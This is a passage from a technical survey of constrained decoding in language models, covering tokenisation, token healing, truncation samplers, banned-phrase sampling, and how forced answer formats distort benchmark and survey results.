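If nearly all of a text's probability is on its canonical tokenisation, the choice between the two targets hardly matters. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing a text's total probability is #P-hard, so checking this exactly is intractable in general. Researchers therefore estimate the total by sampling or by searching for the most likely tokenisations.

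In most estimates, a text's non-canonical tokenisations add little to its probability. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, found that including them changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, though by more for text with long, complex words. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* likewise found most of the probability on the canonical tokenisation.

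Vieira and colleagues (2024) report a much larger effect. They measured how many bits per byte four models need to encode a text, where fewer bits mean better predictions. Adding up the probabilities of the likely tokenisations reduced the number of bits per byte by 16% to 19%, for example from 0.66 to 0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B. But they used only the first 4,000 bytes of one test set, WikiText, which has unusual spacing around punctuation and headings. For one WikiText passage, the canonical tokenisation has only 2.7% of the probability under GPT-2 and ranks fourth among the possible tokenisations.

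That passage comes from a later study, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which took canonical tokenisation itself as the constraint and compared a mask with true conditioning. The table gives the average number of bits per text under each method, for two of the six models tested.

| Test set and model | No constraint | Masked | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
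| Penn Treebank, GPT-2 small | 201.0 | 200.7 | 199.1 |
| Penn Treebank, Llama 3.1 8B | 161.5 | 161.5 | 160.1 |
| WikiText, GPT-2 small | 369.2 | 367.0 | 367.3 |
| WikiText, Llama 3.1 8B | 248.2 | 245.8 | 246.8 |

Every improvement is about 1% or less. Conditioning saves log₂(1/p) bits on every text, where p is the probability that the model's output is canonical throughout. For Llama 3.1 8B, the saving is 1.4 bits, so p is about 38%, and most of the complete texts the model generates contain at least one non-canonical split. The true probability may be somewhat higher, because the estimate comes from weighted masked samples, which tend to underestimate it.

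Masking did better than conditioning for five of the six models on WikiText, but worse for all six on Penn Treebank. This may be partly because the benefit of masking accumulates token by token, and WikiText's texts are about two and a half times as long as Penn Treebank's. Vieira and colleagues still prefer conditioning because it preserves the relative probabilities of canonical texts. They did not test whether either method improves the text a model generates.

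### Accuracy without bridge tokens

Forbidding bridge tokens can do far more harm than these likelihood differences suggest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a constrained decoder minimally invasive if it can still generate every valid output that the unconstrained model can generate for the same prompt. Such a decoder can still distort the probabilities of those outputs, because the definition only requires that they remain possible.

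Their own decoder, DOMINO, has a lookahead setting that limits how far a token may extend beyond the current terminal. With unlimited lookahead, it permits every bridge token that keeps the text valid. They tested it on 400 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with five worked examples in the prompt and answers in JSON.

| Lookahead | Mistral 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 41.5% | 15.5% |
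| 0 | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Unlimited | 41.8% | 15.7% |

The grammar is the same in every masked row, so the format cannot explain the losses. With unlimited lookahead, Mistral solved one more problem than without a mask. It did worse when only some bridge tokens were permitted than when none were. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues read the outputs and found that missing bridge tokens had caused the models to produce irregular whitespace and prevented Llama-2 from writing a list of more than one object. The Llama-2 figures are less certain, since the same paper elsewhere gives Llama-2's accuracy without a mask as 26.2%.

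The DOMINO paper also compares its method with existing software. Mistral's accuracy was 34.5% with a template from the Guidance library, which inserts the fixed parts of the JSON, and 40.3% with a Guidance grammar that did not restrict whitespace. It was 37.5% with llama.cpp. On a task of finding names in text, accuracy fell from 21% without a mask to 9.8% with the template. These results are harder to interpret because a template fixes the layout as well as the tokens. They also describe software from early 2024.

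Unusual spellings do not always do this much damage. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, split the input text at random places and found that instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their performance across 20 benchmarks. Models without instruction tuning did worse. They treated the odd splits as misspellings, imitated them and began to produce nonsense. But the study changed only the input, whereas a mask without bridge tokens also restricts what the model can write next.

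### Prompts that end inside a token

Tokens also cannot cross the end of a prompt or of text that a template has inserted. Given "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 continues with "one" with probability 0.98. Vieira and colleagues (2024) show that adding a space to the end of this prompt reduces the probability to 0.0000005. This happens because the model normally generates the space and the word as one token, and the prompt already contains the space.

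In English, users can avoid this by not ending a prompt with a space. That is harder in code, where a punctuation mark often ends in the middle of a token. Xu and colleagues found that this happens 50% to 68% of the time with six of the seven tokenisers they examined. They then asked models to repeat a text and supplied its beginning, cut at a natural boundary that fell inside a token. The correct continuation was typically about a thousand times less probable than when the cut matched a token boundary. Accuracy was 60 to 95 percentage points lower, and larger models did no better.

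The usual remedy is token healing, which Guidance uses. It removes the last token of the prompt and then permits only tokens that begin with the removed characters. In the proverb, it removes the space, and the model can write " one" as usual. Removing one token is not always enough. For example, GPT-2's tokeniser ends "Hello, worl" with ` wor` and `l`. After token healing removes the `l`, the most probable token that fits is `l` again, and the model then writes "worlwide".

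An exact method considers every token sequence that covers the prompt, including those whose last token extends past the prompt's end. "Hello, worl" has 36,608 such sequences, but the one ending in ` world` has 98.2% of the probability. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the calculation fast by keeping only canonical sequences, which differ only near the end of the prompt. They cut English documents at random points and measured how often OLMo2-1B, a small open model, correctly predicted the next character.

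| Method | Next character correct |
|---|---|
| No correction | 29.5% |
| Token healing (removes one token) | 71.6% |
| Removing two tokens | 76.3% |
| Removing four tokens | 75.4% |
| Exact conditioning on canonical sequences | 81.6% |

Token healing is a mask that enforces the constraint that the text must begin with the prompt. The gap of five to ten points between it and the exact method is therefore another measured difference between masking and conditioning. Hayase and colleagues think that removing four tokens did worse than removing two because the model often re-spelled the removed text in a non-standard way. The gap may also arise partly because the exact method adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that start with the same character, while the others pick the single most probable token.

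### What current engines do

Masking software now generally permits bridge tokens, which cross terminals. In 2024, Koo and colleagues reported that grammars in Outlines, an open-source masking library, still forbade them. By August 2026, Outlines and two other libraries, LLGuidance and XGrammar, accepted any tokenisation of a valid text, according to *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026). The paper also reports a test of whether allowing every tokenisation changes the output when a model picks from a fixed list. Qwen3-8B produced 100 greedy outputs for each of four list sizes, ranging from 500 to 5,000 permitted values. A mask that permitted every tokenisation and one that permitted only canonical tokenisations gave identical tokens every time.

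Unusual tokenizations can still appear when the required format is not the one the model would choose. Zhang and Arora (2026), in *Grammar-as-a-Drafter*, required a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to write JSON with fixed indentation. After the opening brace and line break, the canonical token is a run of three spaces, but the model gave a single space about 1.3 times the probability, so greedy decoding chose the single space. The model then continued with short tokens, splitting "house" into `h`, `ous` and `e`, and used about 40% more tokens overall.

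Some engines save time by inserting text directly where the grammar allows only one possibility, instead of having the model choose the tokens. Zhang and Arora's method, which they built for the serving engine vLLM, inserts the text's canonical tokens. It made generation about 2.7 times as fast when the engine handled one request at a time. With these tokens inserted, the model conditions on a different tokenization of the same text, so it may choose different values for the fields that follow. Outputs with the method were not systematically more or less probable under a high-precision copy of the model than outputs without it. Still, an engine's speed settings can change a model's answers under the same schema, so experiments that compare masks need to keep those settings fixed.

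## Top-k, nucleus sampling and banned words

Text-generation software often masks tokens even when no output format is required. Top-k and nucleus sampling exclude tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and banned-word lists exclude particular expressions. The formulas for the masked distribution still apply when the software rescales the remaining probabilities after each step. Developers use these masks to get better text, whereas they use a grammar so that other programs can read the output.

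### Truncation as a mask

Top-k sampling permits the k most probable next tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, permits the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9. If the next-token probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, top-k with k = 2 permits the first two tokens, and nucleus sampling at 0.9 permits the first three. The total probability of the permitted tokens is at least 0.9 at every step of this nucleus sampling, but with top-k it can be far lower when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

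Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, explain why truncation might help. Training heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to a text in its training data, so the model learns to give every token some probability in every context. Suppose the least plausible tokens have a total probability of 0.001 at each step. A text of 200 tokens then has an 18% chance of containing at least one of them, and one can spoil the rest of the text.

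Meister and colleagues tested this idea on three small models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, using human-written web text and the predictions of a larger model, GPT-J, as references. Stronger truncation made the sampler's tokens more probable under the reference, which they call a gain in precision, but made the reference's tokens less probable under the sampler, which they call a loss of recall. Most settings gave zero probability to some tokens that the human writers had used. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) calls this loss a blind spot and defines an exclusion rate to measure it.

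Meister and colleagues also scored whole texts with MAUVE, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing. Intermediate settings scored higher than those with the highest precision. Some truncation therefore helped these models, but this result combines the effects of removing tokens and rescaling at every step.

### Rescaling once instead of at every step

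Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, separated the two effects by defining a whole-output version of each truncation rule. This version permits the same outputs as the ordinary one but rescales P only once, so it is P conditioned on every token of the output surviving truncation.

The KL divergence between the two versions, in either direction, is provably at most T × log(1/m), where T is the maximum length and m is the smallest permitted mass. For nucleus sampling at 0.9 and 512 tokens, this limit is 54 nats. For some models, the divergence provably grows in proportion to length.

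Gareev and colleagues sampled the whole-output version with Markov chain Monte Carlo, using the acceptance rule of the Restart sampler described earlier. They drew 500 ordinary truncated texts for each text they kept, and kept 200 texts per setting. They used four models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The prompt contained only a marker that separates documents, so the kind of document was also sampled from the model. The table gives MAUVE scores for the largest model.

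| Setting | Rescaled at every step | Rescaled once |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.587 | 0.534 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 0.288 | 0.038 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 0.489 | 0.154 |
| Top-k, k = 10,000 | 0.515 | 0.431 |
| Nucleus, 0.5 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 0.507 | 0.110 |
| Nucleus, 0.99 | 0.561 | 0.278 |

Without truncation the two versions are the same distribution, so the difference in the first row is sampling noise. In every other row, removing the distortion made the text less like human writing, and the same was true of the smaller models in most settings. Removing it also made the texts more alike, and at a nucleus threshold of 0.9 a measure of their overlap was ten times as high.

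Gareev and colleagues propose three reasons. First, whole-output truncation produces shorter texts, because ordinary truncation divides by the permitted mass at every step and so raises the probability of long texts most. Second, it favours texts with very high probability under the model, which are often dull or incoherent. Third, it makes repetitive loops more likely, relative to varied text, than ordinary truncation does. In a loop, the model gives each next token a probability close to 1, so the permitted masses are also close to 1, and dividing by them raises the loop's probability less than that of varied text.

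Future validity here is the probability that the model, writing freely, never picks a token that truncation would remove. Suppose that in ordinary prose the tokens truncation keeps have a total probability of 0.92 on average. A free sample of 300 tokens would then survive truncation about once in 70 billion attempts, whereas a memorised copyright notice may survive nearly every time. The published samples are consistent with this. Whole-output truncation produced a Kubernetes copyright notice, the opening of an XML file and a text consisting of the number 1, while ordinary truncation at the same settings produced prose about politics, medicine and football.

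### Does less distortion mean better text?

Future validity favors branches that fit the format the user wants when the constraint is a JSON grammar, but under truncation it favors short, predictable texts that the user has not asked for. Gareev and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence that matching a conditional distribution more closely does not always improve output, but weak evidence about grammars.

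The study by Gareev and colleagues doesn't show that distortion is good in itself, because sampling without truncation, which involves no distortion, scored about as well as the best truncated settings on all four models. They suggest that moderate distortion may help, but the differences behind that suggestion are within the margin of error. The study relied on automatic scores and small models.

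In *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, Kempton and Burrell (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about truncation. They attribute Gareev and colleagues' result to text length, and they find that whole-output versions do better when both versions produce equally diverse text. Matching diversity makes a considerable difference because the whole-output version is much less diverse at the same threshold. They also argue that distortion is the main reason top-k does worse than nucleus sampling. However, they judge quality by mathematical proxies, while MAUVE compares the output with human text, which may partly explain the disagreement between the two papers.

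Kempton and Burrell find that how much the distortion varies between outputs matters more than its average size. This agrees with the formula for the avoidable gap, which is zero when every output has the same W. The variation also leaves a statistical trace, which *TempTest* uses to detect machine-written text.

At each step, standard top-k rescales the probabilities of the surviving tokens by the same factor, which preserves their ratios. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (2025) tests rules that change these ratios and finds that they can perform competitively with standard top-k on GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.1 8B.

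A large difference between two distributions may also have little effect on accuracy. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) compares truncation rules. Most rules keep some number of the most probable tokens, so for any two of them, one rule's permitted set contains the other's at each step. The total variation between the two resulting distributions at that step is one minus the ratio of the smaller permitted mass to the larger. If one rule keeps 0.90 of the probability and the other keeps 0.95, the total variation is about 0.05.

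These small differences add up over a long text. Khanbayov and Kurban ran pairs of samplers on shared random draws, so both produced the same text until a draw landed on a token that only one of them permitted. One pair compared nucleus sampling at 0.95 with min-p at 0.05, which keeps every token at least 5% as probable as the most probable one. On school mathematics problems, the two texts diverged within 256 tokens 73% of the time and within 1,024 tokens 93.5% of the time. Yet across eight pairs of settings, accuracy differed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

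Small gains are also hard to detect. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that detecting a one-point difference takes roughly 15,000 to 24,000 questions if both samplers answer each question once with independent random draws. None of the four benchmarks they used has that many. They also cite a dispute over min-p, whose reported advantage disappeared when other researchers gave the competing samplers equal tuning.

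### The order of truncation and masking

When software uses both truncation and a grammar, the order in which it applies them can change the result. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the grammar forbids A, and the nucleus threshold is 0.9. Truncating first keeps A and B, because their total is 0.9. The mask then removes A, so the sampler always picks B. Masking first removes A and rescales B to 0.75 and C to 0.25. B alone doesn't reach the threshold, so C is kept too and the sampler can pick either.

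Truncating before masking can leave no tokens to sample. In the earlier PyTorch case, the model assigns 99.59% probability to the forbidden token `rank` after `matrix_`. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 would keep only `rank`, and the mask would then remove it. Masking first leaves at least one token whenever the grammar permits one, but it can keep tokens that truncating first would have removed, such as C.

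Software masks first if it adds minus infinity to the forbidden logits before sampling begins. This requires testing the whole vocabulary at every step, which llama.cpp often avoids. Debian's copy of llama.cpp's sampling code, *sampling.cpp*, keeps the grammar separate from the chain of truncation steps, so the program can apply the two in either order. In December 2025, *common : restore grammar-based rejection sampling* (ggerganov, 2025) returned the program to an older method because grammar sampling was slow and widely used.

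With that method, llama.cpp first draws a token from the truncated distribution and tests only that token. If the grammar forbids it, the program masks the whole vocabulary, truncates again and draws a new token. Without truncation, this is equivalent to an ordinary mask, but with truncation it mixes the results of truncating before masking and masking before truncating. In the example, the first draw gives B with probability 1/3. Otherwise it gives A, which the grammar forbids, and the second draw gives B with probability 0.75.

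| Method | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate, then mask | 1 | 0 |
| Mask, then truncate | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Draw, test, and mask only if needed | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Which of these is correct depends on the reference distribution. If the reference is the model as the user normally runs it, with truncation on, C should never appear. If the reference is P, C should remain possible, and truncation is part of the distortion.

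Temperature raises a similar problem. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so values above 1 flatten the distribution. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) notes that truncating before applying the temperature makes the permitted set independent of the temperature. In the example without the grammar, nucleus sampling at 0.9 would then keep A and B at any temperature. If the software applies a temperature of 2 first, A and B total only 0.81, so C also stays in. Two engines with identical settings can therefore sample from different distributions, so an experiment on masking has to report the order or turn truncation off.

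### Banned words and phrases

Almost every text satisfies a ban on a word or phrase, but a mask can enforce it badly when the banned expression spans several tokens. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) studies bans on the stock expressions that models overuse in fiction. The name "Elara", for example, appears about 85,000 times as often in stories by Gemma-3-12B as in human writing. The simplest way to enforce such a ban is to forbid the first token of each expression. If "catatonic" consists of `cat` and `atonic`, this bans every word that starts with the token `cat`.

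The Antislop sampler instead lets the model write freely until a banned expression appears in full. It then goes back to the expression's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength setting, and draws again.

Suppose that at some point in a story the model gives `cat` a probability of 0.5 and completes it as the banned word "catatonic" 90% of the time. The other 0.5 goes to words that are not banned. The methods then differ widely in how often they produce a word starting with `cat`.

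| Method | Word starts with `cat` |
|---|---|
| Ban the token `cat` | 0% |
| Ban only `atonic` after `cat` | 50% |
| Antislop sampler at full strength | 5% |
| Conditional distribution | 9.1% |

The ordinary mask bans only `atonic`, which forces half of all outputs into unlikely words such as "catalogued". Backtracking comes much closer to the conditional distribution but does not match it, because after one failure it practically rules out `cat` at that position, including the harmless words that start with it. If backtracking redrew with the original probabilities, it would be rejection sampling from that point and would match the conditional distribution for the word exactly.

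Paech and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma-3-12B with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. The model wrote 1,000 texts under each condition, and GPT-5 scored their quality from 0 to 100. The score was 67.8 without a ban and fell to 28 with token bans for 8,000 patterns, which produced repetitive, misspelled and incoherent texts. The Antislop sampler removed every banned pattern and scored slightly above the unmodified model.

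They also fine-tuned the model in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Their own method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), adjusts the model only at the point where a banned expression would begin. It raises several alternatives above the rejected token and penalises changes to the rest of the vocabulary.

| Method | Patterns on the list | Banned patterns removed | Quality | Variety of vocabulary |
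|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0 | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO preserved quality much better than DPO did, though it removed only 66% of the banned patterns from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning changes P itself, so it adds no work during generation. Backtracking, by contrast, reduced tokens generated per second by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

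The collapse under token bans is probably due more to the words they forbid by accident than to the rescaling of the remaining probabilities. Masks without bridge tokens lose valid outputs in a similar way. The small gain from backtracking is less certain, because the scoring rubric includes repetition, so removing overused phrases can raise the score directly, and no human readers checked the ratings.

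A strict ban is also a problem when the user asks for the banned word. At lower strengths, the Antislop sampler allows a banned expression if the model has no good alternative. In an example from Paech and colleagues, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "Mural" 0.0005. At a strength of 0.2, the sampler lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5% as probable as "Tapestry", so a min-p threshold of 0.1 excludes it and the sampler outputs "Tapestry". At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed 90% of banned patterns in ordinary stories but allowed them freely when the prompt required them.

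## Forced openings and forced choices

Some masks add no distortion but still produce answers that the model would rarely give without them. Suppose a program prompts a model to say whether it agrees with a statement, permits only the tokens `yes` and `no`, and stops after one token. Without the mask, 90% of replies start with a remark that an AI has no opinions, 6% with `yes` and 4% with `no`. With the mask, the model answers `yes` 60% of the time. Rejection sampling also gives 60%, after ten attempts on average, because both methods divide the probabilities of `yes` and `no` by their sum, 0.10.

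An opening that all valid outputs share, such as `{"answer": "`, doesn't change this. Only the tokens after the answer can make a difference. If the model writes the closing quotation mark less often after `no`, because it sometimes continues with "no, but", the conditional distribution gives `yes` slightly more probability than the mask does.

Apart from that small correction, the samplers described earlier would make no difference here. A model's next-token probabilities are the same whether the model or the mask chose the text so far. Rejection sampling would discard outputs until the model happened to write the opening unaided, and then continue from the same text. The answer can still differ from an unconstrained one, because the probability of every other kind of reply goes to the permitted answers and the model continues from an opening it would rarely have written. Only a different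 prompt, opening or set of permitted answers can change that.

### Continuing from an unlikely beginning

In the algebra example from Reddy and colleagues, the model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x. After the mask forces it to open a JSON object, the model gives 27 a probability of 0.46 and outputs it. The correct answer is 14. Since 27 is the value of 2x − 1, the model may have stopped at an intermediate step. If it first writes a draft without the mask and then fills in the object with the draft in context, it gives 14 a probability close to 1.

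Reddy and colleagues argue that a series of improbable formatting tokens can shift the model's predictions for the answer. Their example doesn't show how much of the error comes from the formatting, because the object also leaves the model no room to write out its working.

In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) changed the forced opening but still gave the model space to reason. The output was always a JSON object with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Le named the reasoning field either `steps` or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps", and varied the name separately in the schema shown in the prompt and the schema enforced by the mask. The model, the order and types of the fields, the masking software and the scoring stayed the same.

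The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, with greedy decoding.

| Model | `steps` in both | Long name in mask only | Long name in prompt only | Long name in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1% | 79.4% | 77.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4% | 69.8% | 77.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.9% | 91.1% |
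| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 15.4% | 13.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 76.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% |

Changing only the enforced name raised accuracy for five models and lowered it for two, and all seven 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Qwen2.5-7B gained 7.8 points (95% CI 5.8 to 9.8), while Llama-3.2-3B lost 12 points (95% CI 9.0 to 15.1).

The accuracy losses may come from a mismatch between the prompt and the mask rather than from the wording. In the two middle columns, the prompt describes one field name and the mask enforces another. When both use the same name, six of the seven models do better with the long name than with `steps`, including both Llama models that lost accuracy when only the mask used the long name. However, this comparison changes the prompt as well as the opening.

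On Math500, a set of harder problems, only two of the seven effects of the enforced name were distinguishable from zero, and both were losses, of 17.8 points for the DeepSeek model and 4.2 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Le repeated the tests three times with random sampling at a temperature of 0.8. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B kept its gain and Llama-3.2-3B its loss, but the DeepSeek model's gain of 6.4 points became a loss of 13.4. The study is good evidence that wording matters, but it offers little guidance on which wording to choose because it tried only one pair of names, on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

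The two names are interchangeable to a program that reads the object, but they define different sets of valid texts and therefore different conditional distributions. The difference in accuracy could remain even if a sampler matched each distribution exactly.

### The first letter and the written answer

Researchers often score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the tokens `A`, `B`, `C` and `D` at the start of the reply and taking the highest. This is equivalent to greedily decoding one token with a mask that permits only those four.

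Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked whether the answer letter matches what the model writes when it answers in full. They gave six chat models 414 opinion questions from American surveys, each in ten random orders of the options, and trained a classifier to identify the chosen option in the written reply. For Llama-2 7B, the two methods disagreed on up to 66% of the questions. Disagreement was lower for larger Llama-2 models, falling to 13% at 70 billion parameters. Refusals accounted for much of the disagreement, since the 7B model refused about half the questions, but many mismatches did not involve refusals.

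The problem also affects factual tests. On MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 subjects, Llama-2 7B's letter and written answer differed 51% of the time. It scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its letters. Mixtral's letter and written answer differed 9% of the time, and its two scores were within half a point of each other.

Telling the model to start with a letter generally reduced the mismatch without removing it. Showing the model an example of the format could make the mismatch worse. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the letter method gave C for Llama-2 70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the model was told to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the choices. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more stable than letters when the researchers perturbed the questions, except for a Mistral model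 whose letters and text already agreed.

These models are old, but *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure in newer ones and distinguishes two errors that cause it. In misalignment, the model's most probable first token is not an answer letter, as in "I believe the answer is A". In misinterpretation, the first token matches an answer letter but has another meaning, like the article "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

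A better sampler can fix misinterpretation, an extreme case of the closing-token exception, but it can't fix misalignment. Suppose a model's output starts with `A` 10% of the time and with `C` 5% of the time. The `C` is always the whole answer, but in four cases out of five the `A` is the article. Comparing first letters favours A by two to one. If a valid output must stop after the letter, 2% of the model's outputs are a valid A and 5% are a valid C, so the conditional distribution favours C.

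Cappelletti and colleagues deal with both errors by starting the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then comparing the letters. Across 14 benchmarks, this forced opening raised the average accuracy of each of eight models by 1.8 to 25.9 points. On MMLU, Gemma-2-9B rose from 33.9% to 72.1%, while Qwen-2-7B, which evidently already started most replies with a letter, rose from 68.9% to 69.1%. A forced opening can therefore help as well as harm. This one makes a letter the natural next token, whereas forcing a bare letter or an opening brace may interrupt a reply the model would have begun differently.

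### A score for a question the model is not answering

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Scoring the Wrong Question* how little probability the permitted outputs can hold without any visible sign. They asked models to predict how many of 100 readers would answer a reading-comprehension question correctly after seeing only a short note about the passage. The permitted predictions were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The prompt quoted the question in full, including its own instruction to reply with A, B, C or D.

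In one case, Qwen3-4B gave the token `A` a probability of almost exactly 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about five in a trillion. Rescaling still turned those five probabilities into a forecast. Without the restriction, the model wrote `A` to answer the quoted question, then gave its prediction, 50, on the next line. The scoring software read only the first position.

Guo and colleagues scored the forecasts by AUC, the probability that a case where the reader was right gets a higher forecast than one where the reader was wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5. The restricted forecasts averaged 0.493 over three Qwen3 models. When the reply began with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the average rose to 0.615, with the same permitted numbers and rescaling. The opening also raised the median permitted mass from below one half to above it on all nine models they scored with this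 prompt. The forecasts were still poor, with a squared error slightly worse than that of always predicting 50%.

A low permitted mass is a warning, but the answer may still be useful. Guo and colleagues also examined a confidence score in lm-polygraph, a library for estimating how far to trust a model's answers. The library prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true, and the score is the probability of the token `True`. On MMLU, `True` and `False` together had a median probability of about one in ten billion or less in the Qwen3 models. The library's unrescaled score was no better than chance at identifying correct answers, with an AUC of 0.503. Rescaling `True` against `False` raised the AUC to 0.660, and to 0.860 on a set of trivia questions. The ratio between two very improbable tokens was therefore informative here, although it was not in the forecasting task.

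A high permitted mass does not guarantee good forecasts either. Deleting the quoted instruction raised the permitted mass in the forecasting task above 0.9998 for the Qwen3 models, but across four models the resulting forecasts ranked readers less well than forecasts made with the added opening. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the permitted mass, reading the model's unrestricted continuation, and testing the score against the outcome it should predict.

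Some papers still score answers using only the probabilities of the answer letters. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) takes the 20 most probable first tokens, keeps those that are answer letters and rescales their probabilities. If none of the 20 gives a usable probability for a letter, the method assigns equal probability to every option, so a model that was about to write something else gets the same scores as one that gave every letter equal probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports rescaled letter probabilities as a measure of confidence but notes that they don't measure the probability of the answer that a model gives after reasoning.

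Dropping the answer options can change which model looks best. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) had models answer freely and used another model to compare each reply with a reference answer. The rankings of several models changed significantly. This comparison removes the options from the prompt as well as from the scoring, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction.

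### Surveys that force a position

Opinions have no correct answer, so researchers can't check accuracy to find out whether restricting a model's survey answers gives misleading results. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examines the Political Compass Test, which asks whether respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements and has no neutral option. In ten of the 12 earlier papers that used the test on language models, researchers wrote prompts to make the models choose.

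Without such a prompt, none of the ten models Röttger and colleagues tested chose an option every time. The most compliant model chose one for 76% of the statements, and four models never did. Of 100 sampled replies without a valid choice, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 argued for both sides and only 6 refused outright. Pressure in the prompt often led models to choose an option, but two GPT-4 versions still gave few or no valid answers. A mask would have forced them to choose an option for all 62 statements.

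Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to write short opinion pieces taking a clear stance on the same statements. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text, and no statement changed in the other direction. Small changes to the wording of the multiple-choice prompt also produced contradictory answers, on 23 statements for GPT-3.5 and 14 for Mistral, so some instability is unrelated to the format. But random instability would not have made all the changes between formats go from agreement to disagreement.

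The lack of a neutral option can create an apparent ranking. In an earlier study, Mazeika and colleagues concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell had GPT-4o compare 11 countries in pairs on two scales. It again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

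Both results can be true of the same model, just as the model in the opening example declines 90% of the time but leans towards `yes` when it can't decline. The forced ranking is relevant to a system that has to choose between two options, but it poorly describes how the model would respond to a user who asked for its view.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a neutral option changes 24 models' answers. They asked each model to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs, and then to choose between actions in dilemmas involving those values. When the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing values, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time.

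Leaving out those neutral answers made the remaining ones more informative. For Llama-3.1-405B, it raised the rank correlation between the model's stated values and its forced choices in the dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Forced answers count a near tie as much as a strong preference, and the neutral option filters out near ties. But when Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to rank the values.

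Forced choices still carry some information, however. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models from ten providers choose between pairs of tasks and then perform the chosen one, and found that all 20 had similar preferences. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for large comparisons, citing evidence that models lean the same way on different political tests, but concedes that a fixed-choice format doesn't capture open-ended reasoning. Agreement between forced tests is evidence of which way a model leans, but not of how strongly it leans or how often it would express that lean.

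There is also no standard correction for the format. *GYROval* (2026) describes the direction of the effect as disputed. Of the earlier studies it cites, one found that survey choices become nearly random after adjusting for option order and labels, another found that cultural leanings grow stronger without closed choices, and a third found that the formats give broadly similar results.

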